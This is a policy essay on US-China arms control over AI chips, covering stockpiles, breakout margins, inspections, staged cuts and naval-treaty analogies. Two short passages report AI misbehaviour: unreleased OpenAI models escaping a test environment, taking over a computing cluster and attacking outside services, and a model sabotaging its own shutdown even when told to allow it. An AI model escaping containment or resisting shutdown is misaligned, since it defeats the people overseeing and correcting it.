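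By early November, about 600,000 Nvidia H200 chips were waiting in Hong Kong while Beijing withheld approval for large imports, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026). Several large internet companies had received about 10,000 each. China might approve fewer than 200,000 in total. Officials wanted companies to use the H200s for training and Chinese chips for inference.

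Nvidia then stopped shipping chips to China. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) reports that the company sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips there in the quarter ending on 25 October and has no current plans to send more. That figure is hard to reconcile with the reported stockpile of 600,000 chips in Hong Kong, because $2.4 billion would buy only about 77,000 chips at $31,000 each, the price of an H100 in 2025. Nvidia may not yet have recorded most of the sales, or the stockpile figure, which came from two unnamed people, may be too high.

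The next table shows how much each quantity would have changed the balance at the end of 2025, counting every chip as one H100-equivalent. "The lead" means how far the five American hyperscalers were ahead of all Chinese owners.

| Chips added to China's stock | China's total | American lead |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.12 million | 13 to 1 |
| 200,000, the reported upper limit on Chinese approvals | 1.32 million | 11 to 1 |
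| 600,000, the reported stockpile in Hong Kong | 1.72 million | 8 to 1 |
| 879,000, the American approvals | 2 million | 7 to 1 |
| 3.4 million, the total requested | 4.52 million | 3 to 1 |

So far Beijing has done more than Washington to keep the ratio near the top of the table. But the chips in Hong Kong are already on Chinese territory, and in a breakout Beijing could presumably move them to the mainland within days. They would still need servers, power and data-centre space, so they are more like chips in sealed storage than chips in use.

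AsiaOne reports that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent have ordered more than 3 million of another Nvidia chip, the RTX Pro 5500, a graphics card that is weaker than the H200 and complies with the export rules. If each had a fifth of an H100's speed, 3 million would add another 600,000 H100-equivalents, though they would be less useful for large training runs.

#### Why the gain is hard to reverse

Suppose South bought 600,000 chips from North. South would have a million, and its breakout time would fall from 30 months to 12. Its margin would fall from 24 months to 6, while North's would stay at −3. The gap between the two margins would shrink from 27 months to 9 without making either state safer.

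Washington can stop new chip sales, as it has before, but it cannot recall chips already sold. About half of those might still work after seven years. Phillips-Robins and Tan think DeepSeek probably trained its 2025 models partly on Nvidia chips that China had imported before the United States tightened its rules in 2023. Nvidia could withhold repairs and software updates, but the buyers would keep the models and algorithms they had already developed.

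Phillips-Robins and Tan would have the United States sell China only chips that perform about as well as the best ones China makes in quantity. The H200 would currently fail this test because it outperforms Huawei's 910C. The rule would keep American progress in chip design from automatically improving the chips China can buy, but each sale would still be permanent.

Selling chips to China does not necessarily persuade it to stop building its own either. Rhodium Group's *Back to the Future*, written when Washington was reopening sales of the weaker H20 in 2025, describes a "sliding scale" on which the United States allows exports of better chips as Chinese chips improve. This gives China an extra reason to support Huawei, because Huawei's advances lead Washington to relax its rules further. Beijing's later limits on the H200 fit Rhodium's view that China would not accept lasting dependence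 on American technology.

Under an agreement, the United States could supply the same chips on the condition that China allows inspections or keeps the chips at sites where the United States could switch them off. After an unconditional sale, the United States would have to bargain for these rights over chips that China already owned.

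## Why the state with more chips might accept tighter limits

Most ways of narrowing the gap would require the United States to give up far more computing power than China. The United States might still accept such terms if it feared a race, expected its lead to fade, or wanted something that only China could give.

### Fear of losing control

A state that expects a race to end in catastrophe might give up its lead to prevent one. Aarne and Petrie's game compares an agreement worth 1 with the expected value of defecting, and the same numbers show how much a leader might pay for a deal. If winning is worth 1.5 and the leader has an 80% chance of winning, then

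largest acceptable sacrifice = 1 − 1.5 × 0.8 × (1 − chance of catastrophe)

| Leader's estimate of the chance of catastrophe | Share of the agreement's value it would give up |
|---|---|
| 10% | None, because it would rather race |
| 20% | Up to 4% |
| 30% | Up to 16% |
| 50% | Up to 40% |

A government that put the risk at 20% might sign a deal that preserved its lead, but it would give up almost nothing to make the terms more equal. It would accept deep cuts only if it thought the risk was much higher.

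Many people in the AI industry are worried. IFP reports that in July 2026 more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to support international work on ways to slow automated AI research. In the same month, unreleased OpenAI models broke out of a test environment, took over one of the company's computing clusters and attacked outside services. IFP considers the risks plausible but hard to measure. President Trump sounds far less concerned. In November he told Asia-Pacific leaders that AI was "almost completely good" but had "some bad elements".

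Fear of AI can also lead a state to develop it faster. In *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake* (2026), Michaela Dodge of the National Institute for Public Policy, an American think tank, and the physicist Michael Hochberg cite tests in which an OpenAI model sabotaged its own shutdown in 79 of 100 runs, and in 7 of 100 when researchers had told it to allow the shutdown. Yet they conclude that the United States should develop AI as fast as possible. A leading state that trusts its own engineers more than its rival's may want to build powerful AI first, and would give up chips only if it feared its own AI as well.

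### A lead that may not last

Washington could get more in return for accepting tighter limits now than later if the American lead in chips is shrinking, but it is unclear whether it is. American companies still make far more chips than Huawei, and Rhodium's forecasts for 2030 include both smaller and larger leads than today's, depending largely on US export policy. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that Chinese chipmakers were "probably many years behind", according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). A government that believes this has little reason to accept tighter limits early.

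A lead in chips can stop protecting a state even if the lead doesn't shrink. Suppose North has 4 million chips, South has 400,000, and neither adds any. If better algorithms cut the computation needed for a breakout by two-thirds each year, the rate that MIRI's researchers cite, then after two years South could do with its 400,000 chips what would have taken 3.6 million at the start.

| Years from now | South's breakout time | South's margin |
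|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30 months | 24 months |
| 1 | 10 months | 4 months |
| 2 | 3.3 months | −2.7 months |

After two years, North would still have ten times as many chips as South but could no longer count on stopping a Southern breakout. North would therefore have good reason to seek limits on South's chips and on algorithms before then, and could offer to cut its own stock in return. But South would know that its position was improving with time, so it might wait, or sign now and demand better terms later.

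### Inspectors in the rival's territory

Early warning can partly replace chips. Suppose South begins a secret breakout that will take 30 months, and North plans to respond with a crash programme. With 4 million chips, North needs three months, so it can finish first if it notices the breakout before month 27. With 1 million chips, it needs 12 months and has to notice before month 18. If North gives up 3 million chips, it therefore has to detect the breakout nine months earlier.

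If North's spies would not notice a breakout by South until month 24, but inspectors would notice it in month 2, North is much safer with the inspectors and fewer chips. But if South can fool the inspectors for more than 18 months, the deal is very bad for North.

The United States also has more to learn from inspections than China does, since China can count many American chips using company reports. IFP recommends that American intelligence agencies develop ways to monitor foreign computing power without permission. The better these methods worked, the less Washington would give up in exchange for the right to inspect.

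### Concessions on other subjects

China could compensate the United States with something other than AI restraint, such as lower tariffs. The two governments already have a "Board of Trade", which is working on tariff cuts for about $30 billion of goods in each direction. Removing a 25% Chinese tariff on $30 billion of American goods would save $7.5 billion a year. In the earlier example of unequal cuts, the state with 16 million chips gave up hardware worth about $400 billion. The tariff savings would take more than 50 years to match that amount.

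Any serious compensation would have to be strategic. But a wider bargain can fail in more ways, because a quarrel over tariffs or Taiwan could then end the limits on AI. The gains and losses would also fall on different people. American farmers might sell more soybeans while Microsoft lost its data centres, so Microsoft would lobby against the deal.

### Terms that the rival would refuse

If the state with more chips insists on keeping its whole lead, the other side may refuse to sign. In the example, South's protection against a Northern breakout is negative until North cuts to 2 million chips, so South might reject any higher cap on North. North would then have to choose between an unequal deal and no deal.

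A limit is nearly worthless to a state if its rival doesn't accept one too. If the United States halted alone, a Chinese company could soon catch up. North might therefore accept tighter limits than South to get South to sign. But this reasoning applies only to a government that already wants an agreement. It also justifies conceding only as much as South needs to sign, and South has every reason to exaggerate how much that is.

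### The Washington Naval Treaty

The United States once offered to give up the most in an arms agreement when it also had the greatest capacity to build. After the First World War, it was racing Britain and Japan to build battleships and battlecruisers, together known as capital ships. On 12 November 1921, at the start of a conference in Washington, Secretary of State Charles Evans Hughes proposed a ten-year halt to construction and named the ships that each country should scrap. The American list included all 15 capital ships that the United States was then building.

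| Country | Ships to scrap under Hughes's proposal | Their tonnage | Limit in the final treaty |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 30 | 846,000 | 525,000 tons |
| Britain | 19 | 583,000 | 525,000 tons |
| Japan | 17 | 449,000 | 315,000 tons |

The three countries, with France and Italy, signed a treaty along these lines in February 1922. The United States finished two of the 15 ships as battleships, converted two into aircraft carriers and abandoned the other 11.

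#### What the United States gained

The United States got equality with Britain, which had long had the world's largest navy, and a capital-ship limit two-thirds higher than Japan's. It also saved a great deal of money. Congress was reluctant to keep paying for the fleet, so Hughes was partly trading away ships that the country might never have finished.

Other agreements at the conference helped. Britain ended its alliance with Japan, which had made American planners fear facing both navies at once. Japan agreed to return the Shandong territory to China, and nine countries promised to respect China's independence. In exchange for Japan accepting the naval ratio, the United States promised not to build new fortifications in the Philippines or Guam.

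This is good evidence that concessions on other subjects can make unequal cuts acceptable. It is weaker evidence that a leader will give up its lead, because the United States ended up tied for first place. Its 5-to-3 advantage over Japan was close to the 7-to-4 advantage in computing power that Plan A would give it over China. The financial incentives are also different today, because governments paid for battleships and saved money by stopping construction, whereas private companies pay for most AI chips and want to buy more.

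#### What Japan resented

Japan had asked for 70% of the American tonnage. Its naval planners thought this was the least they would need to defeat an American fleet weakened by crossing the Pacific. Hughes held out for 60%, helped by codebreakers who were reading Tokyo's instructions and could see that Japan would give way. One of them, Herbert Yardley, revealed this in a 1931 book, to some outrage in Japan.

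Many Japanese officers saw the lower ratio as a mark of inferior status and a military handicap. The dispute grew after 1930, when a treaty signed in London extended the limits to smaller warships. A nationalist shot Prime Minister Hamaguchi Osachi, whose government had accepted the treaty, and Hamaguchi died the following year.

#### How the treaty ended

Japan gave the required two years' notice in December 1934, and the treaty expired at the end of 1936. In November 1937 Japan began building the *Yamato*, a battleship of about 64,000 tons that took four years to complete. The treaty had limited a single ship to 35,000 tons.

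The treaty had no inspectors, and it could work without them partly because battleships took years to build and shipyards were hard to hide. Even so, Japan understated the size of some cruisers and hid the *Yamato* behind screens. A state leaving an AI agreement would already have working chips, so two years' notice would protect the other states much less.

The United States also weakened its own position. The treaty's ratio allowed it to stay ahead of Japan but didn't guarantee that it would. For much of the treaty's life, the United States built fewer of the smaller warships than the rules allowed, while Japan built close to its limits.

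### The argument that China would cheat

Dodge and Hochberg think the weaker state would exploit any such agreement. In their view, China wants AI arms control because it is behind and would gain by slowing everyone else down. China would also expect American companies to obey the rules, because US courts enforce the law, while the Chinese Communist Party could make sure Chinese companies ignored the rules.

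Even identical limits would therefore bind the two states unequally, and tighter limits on the leader would make this worse. Suppose North cuts its stock from 4 million chips to 1 million, and South, which may keep 400,000, secretly obtains 600,000 more. North believes it leads by 2.5 to 1, but both states have 1 million chips. Without the agreement, North would still have led by 4 to 1 after South obtained the extra chips.

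Dodge and Hochberg doubt that inspectors could prevent this. The same AI model can write a legal brief and then help with a phishing attack without any visible change in the equipment. They argue that chip time, trained models and engineering talent cannot be inspected or capped. They say the AI model Claude largely wrote the part of the article that makes this argument. They also point to leaks in existing export controls. In Singapore, prosecutors charged three men over servers allegedly bought under false pretences, and at least 11 Chinese organisations have sought to use restricted American chips through cloud services.

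Detection might not be enough either. After the First World War, other governments knew that Germany was violating the Treaty of Versailles, but they lacked the will to enforce it. Inspection can't solve that problem, which would be worse for a state that had already destroyed its surplus chips.

Dodge and Hochberg would instead deny China chips, chipmaking tools and cloud access for as long as possible. They cite estimates that the West's control over these supplies has a half-life of five to ten years. This policy also requires officials to know where chips go, which is in tension with the claim that chip time cannot be capped. But an embargo can work with worse information, because a leaky embargo would still leave the United States ahead, while a leaky cap might not.

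The historical record of compliance with arms treaties is mixed. The Soviet Union destroyed its missiles under the INF Treaty, and members of the European conventional forces treaty made most of the required cuts. China has never had an AI arms agreement to break, so the prediction that it would break one rests largely on its conduct in trade.

American companies would probably obey the limits. In the journal version of their article, Dodge and Hochberg describe a vague letter from the Commerce Department in June 2026 that led Anthropic to withdraw its newest models from public release. But the American government can leave an agreement, as it did with the Iran deal and the INF Treaty, so the companies' obedience would not assure China that the next president would stay in this one.

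### Extending the lead first

IFP is less hostile to negotiation. It wants the United States to extend its lead now, to gain more time and leverage to manage automated AI research, while preparing for possible cooperation with China. To extend the lead, it recommends stricter controls on chips and chipmaking equipment, better security for American models and more electricity for data centres.

On the second, it recommends research on verification, including a data centre built so that outsiders could check all its work. It also recommends joint American and Chinese guidelines for managing rapid gains in capability. IFP uses "pacing" to mean moving chips and people from the most dangerous automated research to safety work or serving customers once that research crosses an agreed threshold. A state could therefore pace its research without giving up any chips.

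The naval treaty is some evidence for this approach, since Hughes could offer to scrap 15 new ships only because the United States had started building them. A longer lead in capability could also make a pause safer, because in Gan's model a leader that is further ahead has more time to catch a cheating follower.

But a larger lead in chips would make a later agreement on chips harder. To reach a ratio of 2.5 to 1, a leader with ten times its rival's stock would have to give up 75% of its chips, assuming the rival gives up none. At 17 to 1, Rhodium's highest forecast for 2030, it would have to give up 85%. The companies that owned those chips would probably be richer and better able to resist the cuts. And China would have good reason to read years of stricter controls as a plan to win, whatever Washington said about cooperating later.

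### The danger of being inspected

Even two governments that wanted the same limits might not be able to verify them safely. Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020), argue that an agreement needs enough openness to prove compliance but not so much that it exposes a state to attack. A deal is possible only if

openness needed to prove compliance < openness that would endanger the state

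Coe and Vaynman find this conflict in three very different settings: Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War, the great powers between the world wars, and the Cold War. American intelligence agencies used the United Nations inspections in Iraq to eavesdrop on Saddam Hussein's security services, and the United States bombed those services in December 1998. A government in Iraq's position could have had good reason to keep inspectors out even if it had nothing to hide.

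The problem could be unusually severe for AI agreements, because an inspector who learns where a data centre gets its power and cooling also learns how to disable it. That knowledge would help South respond to a breakout, but it would be equally useful in a surprise attack.

The leader also has more technical secrets to lose. In Gan's model, most of the follower's early progress comes from the leader's ideas. If foreign inspectors saw the leader's training methods, they could take that knowledge home, and the leader could lose some of the advantage it had kept after giving up chips.

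Inspectors can check a limit on the number of chips by counting them, or watching them being shredded, without reading any code. A cap on chips might therefore fit between the two levels of openness even where a ban on certain research did not. Inspections would still reveal where the chips were, and inspectors looking for hidden chips would ask for access to places that had nothing to do with AI.

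### US policy at the end of 2026

No government has publicly proposed that the state with more AI chips accept tighter limits on them. Existing unequal limits mostly restrict the state with fewer chips, through American export controls.

#### The September dialogue

Xi Jinping visited the White House in late September 2026. Xi said that AI should always remain under human control, while Trump argued for unfettered development to keep America's lead, according to The Business Times' *'Under human control'* (2026). Afterwards the two governments announced a regular "Super Intelligence Dialogue" on risks and benefits, and a channel for telling each other about AI incidents. "Super intelligence" here means AI in general, which is how the Trump administration uses the term.

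The announcement contained no limits on chips, training or research, and no inspections. The White House did not say what counts as an incident (Stan 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*). Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, writes that it was also unclear what either side would have to tell the other. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, said that the dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". Washington has also asked the G20 group of large economies not to govern AI.

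Analysts quoted in CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) still thought the new working groups could keep disputes from escalating. An incident channel wouldn't lengthen any state's breakout time by itself, but it could also be useful in an arms agreement, because a state that noticed something suspicious would have somebody to ask.

#### What followed in November

On 10 November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that the United States and China expected to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The plan did not include a commitment to slow AI development (*US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China*, 2026). Six days later, the Commerce Department issued new restrictions on the chips that Chinese developers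 rent abroad.

Trump and Xi met again on 19 November, in Shenzhen. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always take part in major military decisions involving AI. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that neither government has explained how this would work. The Chinese account, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (Xiong, 2026), reports that Xi called for coordination on AI security risks and for human control of AI, but mentions no military agreement.

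A promise about military decisions would not require either country to give up any chips. Bessent said that competition would not affect it. He also said that American laboratories had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against dangerous Chinese models, which is nearly the opposite of the case for trading that lead away.

#### Trump's opposition to regulation

Trump told the Asia-Pacific leaders' meeting in Shenzhen that the United States would not allow anything that would "control and stifle" AI. News reports disagree about the rest of the sentence. IANS's *Trump opposes AI curbs at APEC, acknowledges risks* (2026), which relies on White House press pool reports, has him opposing "any form of robust regulation", while Hürriyet Daily News' *‘US opposes globalist regulation of AI’* (2026) has "globalist regulation". The second wording would cover only international rules,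 while the first would also cover strict domestic laws. A binding cap on American chips, checked by Chinese inspectors, would conflict with both.

Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami, their fourth meeting of the year. According to AsiaOne, the unresolved issues include import duties and a tariff truce.

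## Which other states would accept which option

Even if Washington accepted tighter limits, a deal would need China's consent, and most versions would also need help from the countries that make chips or could host them. Few of these governments have said much about limiting AI chips, so predictions about what they would accept are based mostly on their interests.

### What Chinese officials have said

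Chinese leaders often call for international rules on AI. In *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System*, Xi (2026) told the World AI Conference in Shanghai that AI must stay under human control and that governments should "forestall loss of control". He also opposed "overstretching the national security concept", presumably a reference to American export controls.

In September 2026 a journalist asked China's foreign ministry about American technology leaders' calls to slow AI down. According to Xinhua's *AI development, governance require practice of true multilateralism* (2026), the spokesperson Guo Jiakun called for stronger safeguards and a global framework, with the United Nations as the main channel. Guo did not endorse a slowdown. Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026) reports that two weeks later Guo welcomed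 further talks with Washington but repeated that the United Nations should be the main channel. In October Wang Yi, China's top diplomat, said the two countries should "jointly discuss globally-applicable rules and standards", according to Xinhua's *China's top diplomat calls for China-U.S. joint efforts on AI development, governance* (2026).

MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) collects the most encouraging statements from China. They include a September 2026 warning by the country's main AI standards body that AI shows signs of "recursive self-improvement" and may develop faster than people can control. None of the statements mentions a limit on chips.

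The evidence on China supports little more than a willingness to talk. *MAD problem* (2026), an article from the *Economist*, reports that Chinese diplomats have floated the idea of "pausing" AI development. But it also reports that Chinese officials at talks in Geneva in 2024 refused to discuss AI safety until the United States lifted its export controls on chips, according to people familiar with the talks. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) suspects that Beijing backs its own AI safety institute mainly to take part in global discussions and may have limited motivation to address catastrophic risks.

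### What China would gain and lose

According to Astral Codex Ten, Plan A predicts that China would accept an enforced tie because it is losing the race. This is an inference from China's position, and Chinese attitudes to arms control make it less certain. Tong Zhao of the Carnegie Endowment says in *MAD problem* that Chinese strategists distrust agreements with a technologically superior state. The "unequal treaties" that foreign powers imposed on China in the 19th century have left officials wary of any deal that might lock the country into second-tier status.

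The form of a limit may therefore matter almost as much as the numbers in it. A common ceiling that forces deep American cuts treats the two states alike, whereas a written ratio of 2 to 1 would give China the kind of lower status that Japan came to resent after the 1922 naval treaty. The answers in the next table are guesses based on interests, because Beijing has not stated a position on any of these options.

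| Option | Attraction for China | Main objection | Likely answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common ceiling | Equality in law and in chips | Inspectors would search for hidden chips | Yes, if it can accept the inspections |
| Fixed ratio in America's favour | More warning of an American breakout | Inferior status in writing | No, unless the ratio moves towards equality |
| Destroying surplus American chips | The next president could not undo it | China might have to destroy some too | Yes |
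| Fabrication freeze | The American lead stops growing | It preserves that lead and idles Huawei | No, unless American cuts come with it |
| Hosting in neutral countries | American chips leave American soil | Many possible hosts lean towards Washington | Yes for American chips, reluctantly for its own |
| Plan A | More chips and published algorithms | An American off-switch for Chinese industry | Uncertain |

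China might lose less from a halt to new training than from a cut in chips. Chinese experts tend to see AI as a source of economic growth, and according to an essay from Fudan University, China's strength is in applying AI cheaply rather than in frontier breakthroughs. A rule that froze capabilities but let companies use existing models would leave that strength intact. But Friedman points out that Chinese leaders might fully understand the risks of AI and still prefer weaker AI under their own control to stronger AI under foreign supervision.

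China may also care more about having enough chips than about having as many as the United States. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* argues that China needs only enough computing power in one place for a single laboratory to match the American leaders. It forecast that the largest training clusters would grow from about 100,000 chips to between 300,000 and 500,000, and eventually to millions. If this is right, Beijing might accept a permanent American lead as long as its own allowance covered one such cluster. Numbers would then be easier to agree on, but China would keep a stock of chips suited to a breakout.

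#### Inspections

China already accepts intrusive inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention. Its white paper *China's Arms Control, Disarmament, and Nonproliferation in the New Era* (State Council Information Office, 2025) reports that China had received 701 inspections by the end of 2024, 508 of them at civilian factories, and that no other member has received more.

China's position on nuclear weapons is very different. According to the same white paper, each country should decide for itself how much to reveal, and openness about intentions matters most at present. China's willingness to admit inspectors to data centres may therefore depend on whether it sees the centres as more like chemical factories or missile bases. In *How China and the U.S. Can Expand Artificial Intelligence Cooperation*, Sun expects mutual transparency about nuclear weapons and other key strategic capabilities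 to be difficult in the near term.

The weaker side also has a military reason for secrecy. CSIS expects China to conceal both its strengths and its weaknesses, perhaps by hiding large clusters at aluminium smelters, where the smelters' heavy electricity use would disguise them. The United States might then discover a Chinese advance only a year or two later. An honest declaration would give up the advantage of secrecy and show Washington exactly how far behind China was.

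Who carries out the inspections would matter too. *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* collects Chinese commentary on the May 2026 summit. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University says there that China would not accept "being folded passively" into reviews designed by the United States alone. Cai favours reciprocal exchanges on incidents and testing methods. None of the scholars quoted proposes limits on chips. An international inspectorate that applied the same rules to both states would resemble the inspection system for chemical weapons, which China already accepts.

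### The Baruch Plan and the order of steps

In 1946 the United States and the Soviet Union tried to agree on international control of atomic energy. The United States had the world's only atomic bombs, probably fewer than a dozen. On 14 June its delegate to the United Nations Atomic Energy Commission, Bernard Baruch, proposed an international authority that would own or manage all dangerous atomic activities, from uranium mines onwards, and search for secret activities. No country would be able to use its Security Council veto to escape punishment for a violation. The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its stock only once the control system was working.

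Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order. Governments would first ban atomic weapons and destroy all existing ones within three months of the ban taking effect. They would work out the controls separately, and the Soviet Union would keep its veto.

Each side proposed that the other take the first risk. Baruch's plan required the Soviet Union to open its mines and laboratories to foreigners while the United States still had bombs, and Gromyko's required the United States to destroy its bombs before anyone could check whether the Soviet Union was building some. The commission approved the American plan at the end of December by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the plan could not work without Soviet consent. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in August 1949.

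The two governments disagreed about the veto and international ownership as well as the order of steps. Stalin had also already ordered a crash programme to build a bomb, so a better order might have failed too.

A similar disagreement over AI seems likely. Washington would want to count China's chips before cutting its own, because hidden Chinese chips would matter more after the cuts. Beijing would probably want the American cuts first. Its white paper says that countries with the largest nuclear arsenals should make "drastic and substantive reductions", and that the other nuclear states should join negotiations "when conditions are ripe". A similar rule for chips would mean American cuts now and Chinese limits at some unspecified date. The Arms Control Association's *China Signals Continuity in Nuclear Policy Paper* says that Beijing has used the nuclear formula to avoid serious talks.

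#### A staged exchange

Millions of chips are easier to trade in stages than a dozen bombs. Suppose North has 4 million chips and South declares 400,000. As before, a breakout takes 12 million chip-months, and detection and response take six months. North gives up a million chips at each of three steps, and each time South opens another third of its sites. Stored chips would take two months to bring back. The last column shows how many chips South could hide before North's lead fell below 2 to 1, if North had destroyed the chips it gave up.

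| Step | Chips North has given up | North's margin if it stores them | North's margin if it destroys them | Tolerable hidden stock in South |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | None | −3 months | −3 months | 1.6 million |
| 1 | 1 million | −2.5 months | −2 months | 1.1 million |
| 2 | 2 million | −2 months | 0 months | 600,000 |
| 3 | 3 million | −1.5 months | 6 months | 100,000 |

At the start, North needs only a very rough count of South's chips, and it doesn't need a precise one until before the third step. Inspections can therefore become stricter as the cuts get deeper, and neither side has to finish its part first. If South stopped cooperating after the first step, North would have lost a quarter of its chips but would still be far ahead.

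The table also shows a problem with relying on reversible steps, which Friedman recommends as part of a gradual approach. If North only stores its chips, South remains unprotected even after the third step. But South's concessions are permanent, because it cannot take back what inspectors learn about where its data centres are. To make the exchange fairer, North could destroy some chips at every step, and South could open its large civilian data centres first, since satellites can find them anyway, and its military sites last.

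Each state could also hand over an encrypted list of all its sites on the first day and release the key to one part of the list at each step. This would prevent either state from changing its list after learning what the other's inspectors can find, without requiring it to reveal everything at once.

Besides cuts, Washington could offer Beijing easier access to American technology. Su Liuqiang of the Shanghai Institutes for International Studies, writing for NCAFP (2026), an American foreign policy group, lists such access among Beijing's aims, along with lower tariffs and restraint in arms sales to Taiwan. Sebastian Mallaby of the Council on Foreign Relations thinks Washington should consider loosening export controls in return for a safety pact, according to Domino Theory. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, would limit the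 talks to exchanging technical practices and leave out export controls.

If Washington made such an offer, renting chips to Chinese companies would be a safer first concession than selling them, because Washington could cut off the companies' access if China closed its sites to inspectors.

In *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, McGuire, a former American official, argues that none of this will work yet because China will refuse serious limits as long as it believes it can catch up. McGuire proposes tightening export controls until the American lead grows from eight months to between 18 and 24, so that Beijing has more to fear from having no agreement. But if Zhao is right about the unequal treaties, a wider lead would also make any American offer look more like an unequal treaty.

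Chinese and Western diplomatic habits may also differ. Xiao (2026), of Tsinghua University, writes in *Inflection Point in an Era of Distrust* that Western governments expect rules and transparency to build trust gradually, while China tends to see trust as a precondition for cooperation. A staged exchange follows the Western approach. Xiao suggests starting with less sensitive subjects, such as crisis channels and reports of AI failures. The incident channel announced in September 2026 fits this suggestion, though it provides no information about either side's chips.

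### The countries that make chips

Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands have the most to lose from a fabrication freeze. TSMC, SK Hynix, Samsung and ASML would lose business, as would the Japanese companies that supply other tools and materials. Even if an agreement let these companies make replacements for the 9% of chips that wear out each year, the replacements would equal only about a tenth of the estimated American supply for 2026.

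These countries would do much better under Plan A because it requires more and more chips. A build-down that allowed replacements might also suit them, since each destroyed chip could lead to an order for a new one.

The two sides of the debate over Plan A disagree about how much choice these countries have. Astral Codex Ten calls them client states on "very short leashes" and expects them to do as Washington and Beijing say. Friedman expects them to bargain over exemptions, access to technology and security guarantees. These countries' response to American export controls falls between the two predictions. According to The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control*, Japan and the Netherlands joined the controls unwillingly and still resist parts of them. The MATCH Act also suggests that allies do not always follow Washington's lead. According to a briefing from Fudan University, a US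 House committee has advanced the bill, which is meant to bring allies' controls on chipmaking machines into line with American ones.

Existing controls mainly affect sales to China, while a freeze would stop sales to everyone. The companies would at least not lose customers to each other. Washington and Beijing could pay them to keep their specialised production lines closed and guarantee them orders for ordinary processors and memory.

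#### Taiwan

Taiwan would be the hardest to compensate. Many Taiwanese believe that the world's dependence on their chips helps protect them, because a Chinese attack would damage China's own economy and give other countries a reason to intervene. A freeze on AI chips would weaken this "silicon shield", though TSMC would still make processors for phones, cars and ordinary computers.

The Cairo Review argues the opposite, that AI chips put Taiwan in danger. If Beijing believed that American companies were close to building human-level AI with chips made in Taiwan, it might act against the island when it otherwise would not. A freeze would remove that motive. It is hard to say which effect is stronger, and Taiwan's government would be taking the risk on everyone else's behalf.

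Washington might have to compensate Taiwan with a firmer promise of protection or more weapons, which would drive China away from the deal. According to Su, one thing Beijing wants is restraint in American arms sales to Taiwan. Money and a guaranteed market for Taiwan's other chips would be less provocative, but they would not replace a lost deterrent.

### Possible hosts

A host state gets rent, investment in electricity and probably a share of the computing power. Gulf states have shown that they want all three, and CSET notes that they can offer capital and centralised government in return. They would probably welcome hosting under a neutral agreement and dislike a build-down that left their sites half-empty.

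Data centres can attract attacks even without an agreement. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue that states would sabotage any rival's bid for control through AI, which makes large data centres natural targets. A neutral host that can switch the chips off may reduce this danger, because rivals would not need to attack a site that its host will shut down. Plan A, by contrast, is designed so that the site can be attacked or seized.

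Canada and Mongolia are harder cases than the Gulf. Canada would have to let the United States destroy Chinese property on Canadian soil, perhaps based on evidence the Canadian government had not seen. If Canada demanded a veto, the American threat would be less believable. The arrangement might be easier to accept if the sites were remote, self-destruct charges were used instead of missiles, and a fund paid for any damage.

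Mongolia has long sought ties with distant powers to balance its two neighbours, Russia and China, so it might welcome American investment. But it has also declared itself free of nuclear weapons, a status China says in its white paper that it respects, and its government may not want a conflict between other countries to begin on its territory. Electricity would be another obstacle. North's 35 million new chips in the earlier example would need about 29 gigawatts if they were B200s, many times what Mongolia can generate now. Whoever built the power stations would have great influence over the country.

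The United States already considers what host countries want when it promotes AI exports. IFP recommends offering partners data centres inside their own borders, to give them legal control, and confidential computing, to protect their data. An arms agreement could promise local data centres quite easily, but confidential computing might conflict with inspection, because technology that hides a customer's data from outsiders can also hide forbidden work.

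### Middle powers without many chips

Two rivals could fix the place of countries such as France, Britain, India and Brazil in AI without asking them. The Paris Peace Forum estimates that the United States has about 75% of the world's AI computing power, China 15% and the European Union 5%. It warns that other states must choose between depending on foreign AI, which could expose them to coercion, and falling behind. A freeze would make that choice permanent for any country that had not yet bought its chips.

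Some other states could try to build frontier AI together instead. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative (2025) thinks Europe and its partners could probably assemble enough computing power, though keeping up would take much more investment. It adds that 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers come from, or work in, countries other than the United States and China. The argument about talent is more convincing than the one about computing power, because Carnegie's Phillips Robins and colleagues found that all of Europe's major publicly reported AI data centres together seem to have less computing power than a single cluster in Indiana.

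Deep cuts by the United States and China would greatly increase other countries' share of the world's computing power. If those countries hold 10% of the 2025 stock, they have about 2 million H100-equivalents. If the two leaders each cut to 1.12 million, which is what China owned at the end of 2025, the other countries' share would rise to nearly half. Many of the chips in these countries belong to American companies, so Washington could control or remove some of them. But a low ceiling would still have to cover these countries, while Plan A could start without them.

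#### What they might be offered

The Non-Proliferation Treaty is the closest model. Most countries promised not to acquire nuclear weapons, and in return the nuclear states promised to share peaceful nuclear technology and negotiate towards disarmament. Many members complain that the nuclear states have not kept their promise. In an AI agreement, middle powers would probably want firmer terms, such as a guaranteed amount of computing power and a date for reviewing every state's limits.

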